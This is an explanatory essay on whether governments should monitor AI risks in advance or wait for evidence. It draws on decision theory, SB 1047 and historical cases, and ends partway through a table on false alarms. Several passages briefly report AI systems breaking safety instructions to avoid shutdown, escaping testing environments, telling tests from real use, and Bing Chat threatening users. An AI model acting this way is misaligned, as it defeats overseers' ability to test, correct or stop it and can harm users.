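# Monitoring AI Risks in Advance or Waiting for Evidence: What Is Agreed and What Is Disputed

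## What is the choice between monitoring a risk and waiting for evidence of it?

Monitoring an AI risk means continually collecting information about what artificial intelligence systems can do, how they behave, how people use them and what harm results. Monitoring by itself restricts nothing. The systems are mostly general-purpose chatbots and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Researchers have already documented some harms from them, such as scams and faked sexual images. Other harms, such as very large cyberattacks or a system that its makers can no longer control, have only begun to appear or may never occur. A government can monitor such a danger before anyone has demonstrated it, or wait until someone does. Many people who disagree about how dangerous AI is would rather monitor. They disagree about what monitoring should lead to,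 and much of that disagreement comes from using the words "risk" and "evidence" to mean different things.

### Risk and uncertainty

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk from uncertainty in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post giving their own views on the blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They associate "risk" with cases where an analyst can assess both how likely an event is and how severe it would be, and "uncertainty" with cases where the analyst cannot reliably estimate one or both. A car insurer deals with risk in this sense, because the records of many thousands of drivers show roughly how often people crash and what a crash costs, and the insurer can set a price accordingly. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921.

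Many of the newer dangers from AI are hard to estimate because historical evidence is limited, models change quickly, and a system's behaviour in a controlled test does not always predict its behaviour in use. People use the word "risk" more loosely in ordinary speech, and "emerging risk" has become a common name for a possible harm whose probability or severity nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

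People can agree that a risk is uncertain and still disagree about what to do. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities, is meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative numbers. Régis and colleagues start from much the same uncertainty but reach a different conclusion. Firms and individuals are adopting AI in the meantime (20.2% of firms in OECD countries in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023), so a government that postpones its decision still allows that adoption to continue.

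### What people mean by evidence

Evidence about an AI risk can concern capability (a system can do something dangerous), tendency (it tends to do it) or harm (harm has occurred). The same risk can have plenty of one kind of evidence and none of another. For cyberattacks, the evidence differs greatly between kinds.

The evidence of AI capability is strong and has grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), a scientific survey that governments agreed to support at a 2023 summit in Britain, reported that AI systems could do low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks. A year later, the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), described a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in real software. By July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary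 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) had cited results on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known vulnerability in a real program. The best new models completed 83.1% of the tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

The evidence of tendency is weaker. The UN panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and Régis and colleagues point to recent incidents in which agents from several leading companies escaped from their testing environments. Neither finding shows how often agents in ordinary commercial use would attack a computer without being asked. A clean test result is also less reassuring than it looks, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Where the danger is a human criminal, the risk depends on the model's own inclinations, but also on how readily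 it complies with harmful requests and how many people make them.

Some harm has occurred. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and attackers with links to states are using AI in their operations. This finding rests partly on security analysis by AI companies, which are best placed to see misuse of their own products but less able to see misuse of other companies' products. Nobody knows how many more attacks there will be, though a minister would probably ask for that figure first.

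Capability tests cannot show how much damage cyberattacks will do. The yearly damage is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from a success. A laboratory test mainly helps estimate the share that succeed, and only under laboratory conditions. Suppose a new model doubles that share. If it also triples the number of attempts, damage rises sixfold. If the number of attempts stays the same and defenders use the model to find and fix flaws first, halving the share again, damage does not change. The second case is plausible. The United Nations panel notes that Firefox developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after they began using advanced models in this work, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The jump in CyberGym scores therefore does not show whether successful attacks will become more or less common. Both editions of the safety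 report treat the balance between attackers and defenders as unresolved.

### Four responses and two kinds of rule

A government or company that hears of a possible danger can ignore it, monitor it, prepare for it or restrict the activity that might cause it. It can also combine several of these responses. In April 2026, AI developers joined large technology and financial institutions in using a new generation of models to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. The developers monitored the risk by testing the models, prepared for it by giving selected organisations the chance to repair their software, and restricted access by keeping the models from the general public.

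The responses differ in what is lost if the danger turns out to be unreal. Monitoring would have wasted some salaries and computing time, and perhaps obliged companies to disclose things they wanted to keep private. Preparation would still be partly useful, because a hospital with repaired software and good backups is also safer against attackers who don't use AI. Régis and colleagues favour preparation, which they call resilience. It involves reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt. Restriction loses the most, since a ban on models that find software flaws would also take them from defenders. But it is the only one of the four responses that stops the activity itself, and people who distrust preparation will argue that some harms are too large to recover from.

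"Waiting for evidence" can mean ignoring a danger until somebody gets hurt, or monitoring it closely without imposing restrictions. People who ignore the danger will probably learn of it from the harm, while those who monitor it have at least a chance of learning from a test result or a near miss.

Governments can do some monitoring themselves, but companies hold much of the information and do not always volunteer it. The law can compel them to, and here lawyers and policy researchers distinguish process regulation from substantive regulation. A rule that every tin of soup must carry a nutrition label is process regulation, because the manufacturer has to measure and print the salt content but can still use any amount of salt. A ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation. In AI, process regulation covers how developers work, with duties to document, test and report, while substantive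 regulation covers what they may build, release or do. For example, a duty to test each new model for its skill at cyberattacks is process regulation, and a ban on releasing any model above a certain skill is substantive. The two can overlap, because a duty to follow one's own safety plan can end up blocking a release. The distinction still matters for the later argument, because Casper and colleagues hold that rules which produce evidence should not have to wait for it.

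### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers choosing among these responses face what Bengio and colleagues, in January 2025, called an "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances rapidly and unexpectedly, so governments will often have to weigh its benefits and dangers without much scientific evidence. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible, for instance if AI capabilities suddenly jump.

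An example arose while the report was being produced. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication the following month, OpenAI shared early results from a model called o3, which did far better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Its result on a key test of abstract reasoning was a breakthrough that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the report, had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. There was not yet any evidence about o3's effects in the world.

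The February 2026 edition restated the dilemma, warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions or even do harm. This is a stronger worry than wasted effort, because a bad rule can stay in place after the guess that led to it has been abandoned. The edition also acknowledges that the dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. The empirical evidence is now robust for some dangers, including harms from AI-generated media, but researchers still rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others, especially those that depend on future capabilities.

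In July 2026 the United Nations panel used the term with a different emphasis. It wrote that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. That sentence omits the danger of acting too early, which is half of the original dilemma. The panel's mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy, but at the launch UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments his own message, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The agreement between these documents is less independent than it looks, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and several of its other members contributed to the 2025 safety report.

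The panel judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" because of improvements in measurement, including harder and more realistic tests, methods for looking inside a model, and tracking of how systems behave after release. The first two could provide earlier evidence of what a model can do and what it tends to do. Tracking after release can detect harm sooner, but only once the harm has begun.

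The problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and put his hope in decisions that people can correct later.

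AI worsens Collingridge's dilemma in at least two ways. First, it can spread quickly. The chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the period when it is easy to control may be short. Second, some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them afterwards, so the developer loses much of its control on the day of release. This practice has no close parallel in cars or power stations. But the worry about entrenched rules follows the same reasoning as Collingridge's, because laws are also easiest to shape when lawmakers know least, and they gain defenders as they age.

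### How it became a dispute in 2024

This choice was mostly a matter for scholars of technology until 2024, when SB 1047, a Californian bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, made it a political issue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and submit their safety plans to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off the models they controlled. Much of this was process regulation, though the off switch was a substantive requirement.

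Opponents said the bill was not based on evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to the governor that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new regulatory regime until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen scholars made an academic case for the position in September 2024. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence behind it should be. The text published by Stanford RegLab, a research group at Stanford University, warns that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. It also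 calls for more transparency from developers and active monitoring of harms after release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The veto was only partly a victory for waiting, though people often remember it as one. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Several of his objections had little to do with how much evidence existed. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. But he added that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and others took up that phrase. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he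 had turned to Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen scholars, and others for help with an analysis of where the technology was heading. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis and said that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks as real and growing.

The two sides were largely talking about different evidence. Lofgren's letter was about evidence of harm, and the bill's supporters had little of it. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, conceded that AI had not yet helped amateurs to design biological weapons or carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. It argued that nobody should want that evidence, because getting it would mean the catastrophe had already happened. On this view, governments and companies have to rely on evidence of what AI can do, and should decide in advance which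 capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Newsom seems to have accepted that governments should not wait for a catastrophe, but his message does not say what lesser evidence would have been enough.

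## Why look for a danger before it has done any harm?

A government can have good reason to look for a danger it thinks is unlikely. A house buyer who pays for a survey usually expects the house to be sound. The survey is still worth its fee if a bad result would stop the purchase, but it is a waste of money if the buyer would go ahead regardless. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. For an AI danger, that value depends on how likely the danger is, how good the monitoring is, and how much time a warning leaves to respond.

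### What a warning is worth

Suppose a new kind of AI system might let criminals shut down hospital computers. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real and nobody prevents it, it causes damage worth L. Prevention costs C and works fully. A government that acts now pays C whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits loses pL on average. With only those two options, it should act when p is greater than C/L.

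A government that monitors spends m on tests, staff and reports. If the danger is real, the monitoring detects it with probability s, and a share q of these true alarms comes in time for prevention. If the danger is not real, the monitoring still raises a false alarm with probability f. The government pays for prevention after every false alarm and every timely true alarm. It suffers the loss when a real danger raises no alarm, or raises one too late. The expected cost of monitoring is therefore:

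m + [psq + (1 − p)f]C + p(1 − sq)L

The following numbers are invented and do not describe any actual AI risk. Let L = 1,000, C = 100, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

| Probability that the danger is real | Act now | Wait | Monitor, all true alarms in time | Monitor, half of true alarms in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 50 | 23.5 + m | 41.5 + m |
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 64 + m | 136 + m |

The 23.5 can be worked out from a thousand separate dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real. Fifty are real, and monitoring catches 40 of them but also raises 95 false alarms. The government pays for prevention 135 times, at a cost of 13,500, and suffers ten losses of 1,000 each, for an average of 23.5 per danger. The government is right to respond to every alarm, because about 30% are true and prevention costs only a tenth of the loss. Monitoring beats waiting as long as m is below 26.5, or below 8.5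 if half the true alarms come too late.

The table also suggests why people who disagree about a danger can agree to monitor it. Without monitoring, a sceptic who puts the probability at 5% would wait, and a worried colleague who puts it at 20% would act now. If the alarms come in time and monitoring costs less than 26.5, both should prefer to monitor. If half the alarms come too late, the colleague should act now, even if monitoring is free.

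People can ignore free information, but they can still end up worse off if they leave the danger unchecked while waiting for it. If half the true alarms come too late, hearing nothing by the last useful date lowers the colleague's estimate only from 20% to about 14%. That is still above 10%, the point at which prevention becomes worthwhile, so the colleague should take preventive measures whatever the monitoring finds.

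Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, doing nothing and testing first. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, considers a feverish child in a region where malaria is common. If no test is available, the fever alone justifies treatment, because the disease can kill and the medicine is fairly cheap. If a test is available, the doctor should use it only if the result could change the treatment. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same rule to tuberculosis. If a patient is so likely to be ill that the doctor would treat them even after a negative result, the doctor should treat without testing.

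The invented numbers give a similar range. If monitoring is free and every true alarm comes in time, monitoring is the best option when the probability of danger is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, an alarm is so likely to be false that the government should ignore it. Above it, the government should act even without an alarm. If half the true alarms come too late, the range shrinks to between about 2.7% and 14%. If monitoring also costs 20, the range shrinks further, to between about 8% and 11%. Monitoring is better than waiting over a wide range of probabilities, but a slow and expensive programme may be worth having only in a few cases.

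Weather forecasters use nearly the same calculation. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calculates a forecasting system's value by counting C against it for each correct warning and each false alarm, and L for each miss. Forecasters can check many warnings against the weather that followed. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so s and f, like p, are largely guesses for the most extreme AI risks. The formula gives the conditions under which monitoring would be worthwhile, but doesn't establish whether they are met.

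The formula is also too simple, mostly in ways that make monitoring look better than it is. If prevention stopped only half the harm, the most the sceptic should pay for monitoring would fall from 26.5 to 6.5. The formula also treats each false alarm as a single wasted payment. But Roulston and Smith (2004) point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that the benefit of warnings depends on how many people comply with them, and therefore on how many earlier warnings were false alarms.

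### Steps that cannot be undone

The formula treats prevention as a single payment and does not distinguish decisions that a government can reverse from those it can't. Economists studied that difference in the 1970s in work on dams and wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year showed that when a step is irreversible and people will learn more later, keeping the choice open has extra value. This result is called the irreversibility effect, and the extra value is called quasi-option value.

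The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government can clear for farming or preserve. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the government leaves it standing for now and later finds that it is valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total. If it proves less valuable, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it then yields 140. Two invented assumptions complete the example: both outcomes are equally likely, and clearing the forest now yields 200. Preserving it forever yields 190 on average, so a government that had to make a final choice now would clear it. But a government that waits can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of 230, which is 30 more than it would get by clearing the forest now.

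Publishing a model's weights is like clearing the forest, because a developer can delay it but cannot undo it. The comparison works only if somebody will learn something useful in the meantime since, as the OECD notes, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The argument therefore does not support a pause in which nobody runs tests.

The argument still allows irreversible steps. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann explain, quoting the original 1974 paper, that irreversibility reduces the benefit of a step, and the decision-maker then weighs what is left against the alternatives as usual. If clearing the forest immediately yielded 250 instead of 200, the government should clear it.

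The case for restricting something early because knowledge is on its way is less straightforward than the forest example suggests. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a substance that people enjoy now and that may prove toxic as it accumulates. They compared two societies facing the same risk and asked whether the one expecting better scientific information should cut its consumption sooner. That society has a reason to put off sacrifices, because it can adjust later, when it knows how bad the damage is. But responding to news, including bad news, also makes its future more variable, which is a reason to be careful now.

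Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies earlier restraint only if "prudence" is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. In a standard version of the model, this is true only if a common measure of risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of that measure have ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

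Irreversibility is a further reason for restraint. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues, where the condition on prudence holds, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. When they made people more risk-averse, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and the net effect could be either more or less restraint. Gollier and Treich later concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* that the advice to be more cautious when more knowledge is coming has "a weak economic basis". This barely weakens the case for monitoring, because Gollier and colleagues assumed that information would arrive and asked how much to restrict in the meantime. But it does undercut the argument that uncertainty and future learning alone justify a restriction.

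### Rules can be hard to undo as well

The irreversibility effect can also favour leaving an activity alone. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that a society may invest in pollution control, learn that the damage is low, and be unable to recover its money quickly. When he built that restriction into a model, early precaution was no longer the best policy. The OECD observes that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover and so is a stable climate. An AI law can also be hard to reverse once companies have reorganised to comply with it.

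Extending the invented example shows how much the ability to lift a rule could be worth. In this version, the danger has a 20% chance of being real, and prevention is a restriction that costs 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The government restricts the activity for one year while it monitors, and any alarm comes by the end of that year. If there has been an alarm, it keeps the restriction, and otherwise it lifts it. The expected cost is 10 for the first year, 21.6 for the chance that an alarm extends the restriction, and 40 for the chance that monitoring misses a real danger. With monitoring costs of m, the total is 71.6 + m, which is less than the cost of the full ten-year restriction if m is below 28.4. It is also less than the 136 + m that monitoring without a restriction costs when half the alarms are late.

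That saving depends on lawmakers lifting the restriction if no alarm comes. If they never do, the cost returns to 100, and the money spent on monitoring is wasted as well. A sceptic who has watched temporary rules become permanent therefore has a reason to oppose even a short restriction. Supporters could answer this objection by writing an expiry date into the restriction, so that keeping it requires a new decision.

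### Harms that appear only in use

So far, monitoring has worked without anyone having to use the dangerous technology. Two economic models of AI adoption differ on whether this is realistic, and they lead to nearly opposite advice.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call the discovery of such uses a "disaster", after which some sectors already using the technology cannot switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster will happen, but people grow more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one. A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so the sectors with the least to lose switch first.

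In their illustration, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is still about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly in this illustration because the damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay only slightly reduces its enormous long-run benefits.

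Acemoglu and Lensman advise readers to treat these conclusions with caution, and the surprising result about growth depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. They also acknowledge that effective rules against misuse could make faster adoption best. Another weakness is that a period without incidents is reassuring only if signs of a real danger would probably have appeared by then. Casper and colleagues warn against this kind of reassurance by citing the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

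The assumption that matters most for monitoring is that people learn about a technology's harms over time, however little they use it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces it with learning by doing. In the paper's model, the chance of noticing that an AI system is harmful equals the share of possible use that takes place. If nobody uses the system, nobody learns anything, and a pause only postpones the discovery.

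With a second set of invented numbers, this can reverse the advice. Suppose full use of an AI tool brings benefits of 100 a year and, if the tool is harmful, damage of 400 a year. The chance that it is harmful is 30%, and the government counts next year's results at 90% of this year's. One year of use has an expected result of 100 − 120 = −20, so a government that could learn nothing would refuse the tool. But in Gans's model, a year of full use shows for certain whether the tool is harmful. If it is safe, the government keeps it and gains another 100, so the second year adds 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63. The total is +43, and the government should adopt the tool at once, even though the expected result of the first year is negative.

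If the government cannot withdraw the tool, the second year adds another expected loss, for a total of −38. Gans accepts this, and finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should slow down because it can learn, much as Acemoglu and Lensman advise. A moderately pessimistic government may still want some early use, because without it the government would have no evidence that could change its mind.

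The disagreement is then about how much a laboratory can find out. With the same numbers, a government that tests the tool for a year before anyone uses it avoids the first year's expected loss. Testing first is better than immediate full use if the laboratory would find more than about three-quarters of real harms, assuming it raises no false alarms. Gans doubts that laboratories can do this for harms that depend on how people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy article about his work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. A laboratory can measure how convincing a false news story is, but it would struggle to show what happens to newspapers, voters and elections after several years of such stories.

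Even where Gans is right about this, a government may not need full adoption. Fisher and Hanemann addressed a very similar dispute in 1985, after other economists objected that some information comes only from developing the land. They agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, oil companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast. But a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anybody cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann added that when development is the only way to learn, the right amount depends on how quickly further development stops producing new information.

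A trial of the invented AI tool with 5% of its possible users would risk an expected loss of only 1 in the first year. If that trial had an 80% chance of exposing a real harm, the total would be about +46, slightly better than full adoption. Gans's formula gives a 5% trial only a 5% chance of detecting a harm. That seems too pessimistic for harms that appear within a single classroom or office, but it may be fair for those that appear only when a whole society has changed its habits. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while their damage can still be limited.

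Schools are a hard case for both models. Gans notes that generative AI could discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but might help them in the longer term through personal tutoring. Few laboratory studies could settle whether it helps or harms them overall. Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as their example of a place where chatbots may be impossible to remove, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. If both are right, a government can't learn enough about the technology until schools use it, and can't easily remove it afterwards. It is probably sensible to try it in some schools and keep others as they are, so that the government can compare the two groups and still has schools that don't depend on the technology.

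The argument for learning through use is much weaker where one failure could be catastrophic, because changing the policy afterwards may not repair the damage. Gans wrote mainly about harms he considered familiar from earlier information technology, such as misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity. He left out the concentration of economic and political power because he was not sure that any learning process could guide policy on it.

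Gans also assumes that the government finds out when use of a system exposes a harm, but that may not happen. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early chatbot for searching the web, became hostile and threatened some of its users. Microsoft changed the product but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind the behaviour. Outside researchers could not learn why the chatbot had behaved this way, even though the public had seen it happen.

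## Has the commoner mistake been acting too early or too late?

In most of the best-known cases from earlier technologies, governments acted too late. Americans went on smoking for decades after researchers had linked cigarettes with cancer, and oil companies played down climate change after their own advisers had warned of it. Governments have also acted too early, as with American controls on encryption. But these cases are not a random sample, so counting them cannot establish which mistake is more common. They are more useful for learning how each mistake happens and how long governments take to correct it.

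### Asking for more proof

Tobacco companies withheld far worse news about their products than Microsoft did about Bing Chat. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. The United States did not require a warning on cigarette packets until 1966, and that warning was a single line.

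In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues quote him alongside S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s. Green helped run the company's campaign of delay, later broke with it, and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

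The oil industry behaved in much the same way. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after a Stanford engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt the world's economic growth. The physicist Fred Singer still argued in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes similar campaigns over acid rain and the ozone layer.

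Casper and colleagues print the 1965 testimony and Singer's sentence next to Zoe Lofgren's 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. It is hard to tell, but the exercise proves less than it seems to. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they asked for evidence they already had. Someone facing a danger that really was speculative would be right to use the same words, so Green's "always" is too strong.

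It is harder to say whether AI companies are doing the same. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, points out that they do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about the results. She also says the comparison is limited, because some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of what they are building. A cynic might answer that these leaders hope to persuade regulators to rely on them for guidance. Bommasani and colleagues also say they do not mean to attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers.

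Tobacco is also a poor guide to what a government should do when evidence is weak, because the evidence on smoking was strong by 1964. The case supports making companies disclose what they know, but it offers much less support for restricting a product because of a danger that nobody has yet been able to study.

### Dangers that nobody had yet observed

Damage to the ozone layer is a closer comparison. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, dates the first clear signal for action to that year. Oreskes and Conway stress that scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and that the prediction motivated people to check. British scientists reported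 a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases.

Ozone depletion is probably the best precedent for monitoring a danger before it has done any harm. Scientists used the theory to decide what to measure, and their measurements strengthened the case for an international agreement. But it was in some ways an easier problem than AI, because chemists could test the suspected reactions in a laboratory and manufacturers could develop substitutes for most uses of ozone-depleting gases.

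When people have no theory of what to look for, they tend to rely on how well things have gone so far. The space shuttle Challenger's nine safe launches were weak evidence that it was safe. A shuttle that failed on one flight in ten would still have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row, and one that failed on one flight in four would have about a 7.5% chance. Engineers had better evidence from the damaged seals they had found in the booster rockets after earlier shuttle flights, and those at the manufacturer advised against the final launch the night before. A near miss can reveal more than a long run of successes, provided that someone with the power to stop the launch takes it seriously.

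Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example of a warning that came while the technology was still easy to change. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were already writing about computer crime in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained and became much harder to remove once businesses and the public depended on it.

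It is difficult to know how much that mistake cost. Bommasani and colleagues put the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars" a year, and in the next sentence put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure is an estimate of what better security at the start would have saved. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that the same early design made the internet's enormous benefits possible. Stricter rules in 1980 might have made the network safer, or they might have left it smaller and less attractive to users.

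### Acting in haste

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that argues against extraordinary government intervention in AI, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government feared that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It restricted exports of the software, proposed that every product include a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

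The government was right that criminals would use encryption, but it underestimated how useful the technology would be to everyone else. People can easily miss this kind of error if they ask only whether a feared danger turned out to be real.

Their second case is weaker. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime by giving instructions. The first draft was hasty, but Congress corrected it through the ordinary legislative process before it could restrict anyone.

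Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a case in which leaving a technology alone worked fairly well. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. But in the wider history of computer security, there was a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

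An early case in AI was GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly fluent English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones over the following months, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November and wrote in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

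Many people remember OpenAI's delay in releasing the largest version of GPT-2 as a false alarm, which is probably fair for GPT-2 itself. However, OpenAI had mainly been watching the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse was only partial evidence about the largest one. The fear also applied to later, better models, which scammers now use. The delay lasted nine months and was easy to reverse, so it did little direct harm, though it may have lost OpenAI some credibility.

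### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection contained only cases in which governments had failed to act on warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), two researchers looked for such cases more systematically.

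Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites for claims that a government had overreacted to a danger to health or the environment. They also interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most from a few works, several of which are sharply critical of regulation. They checked each one against reviews by international bodies or national agencies, or against the scientific literature if there were no such reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

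| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

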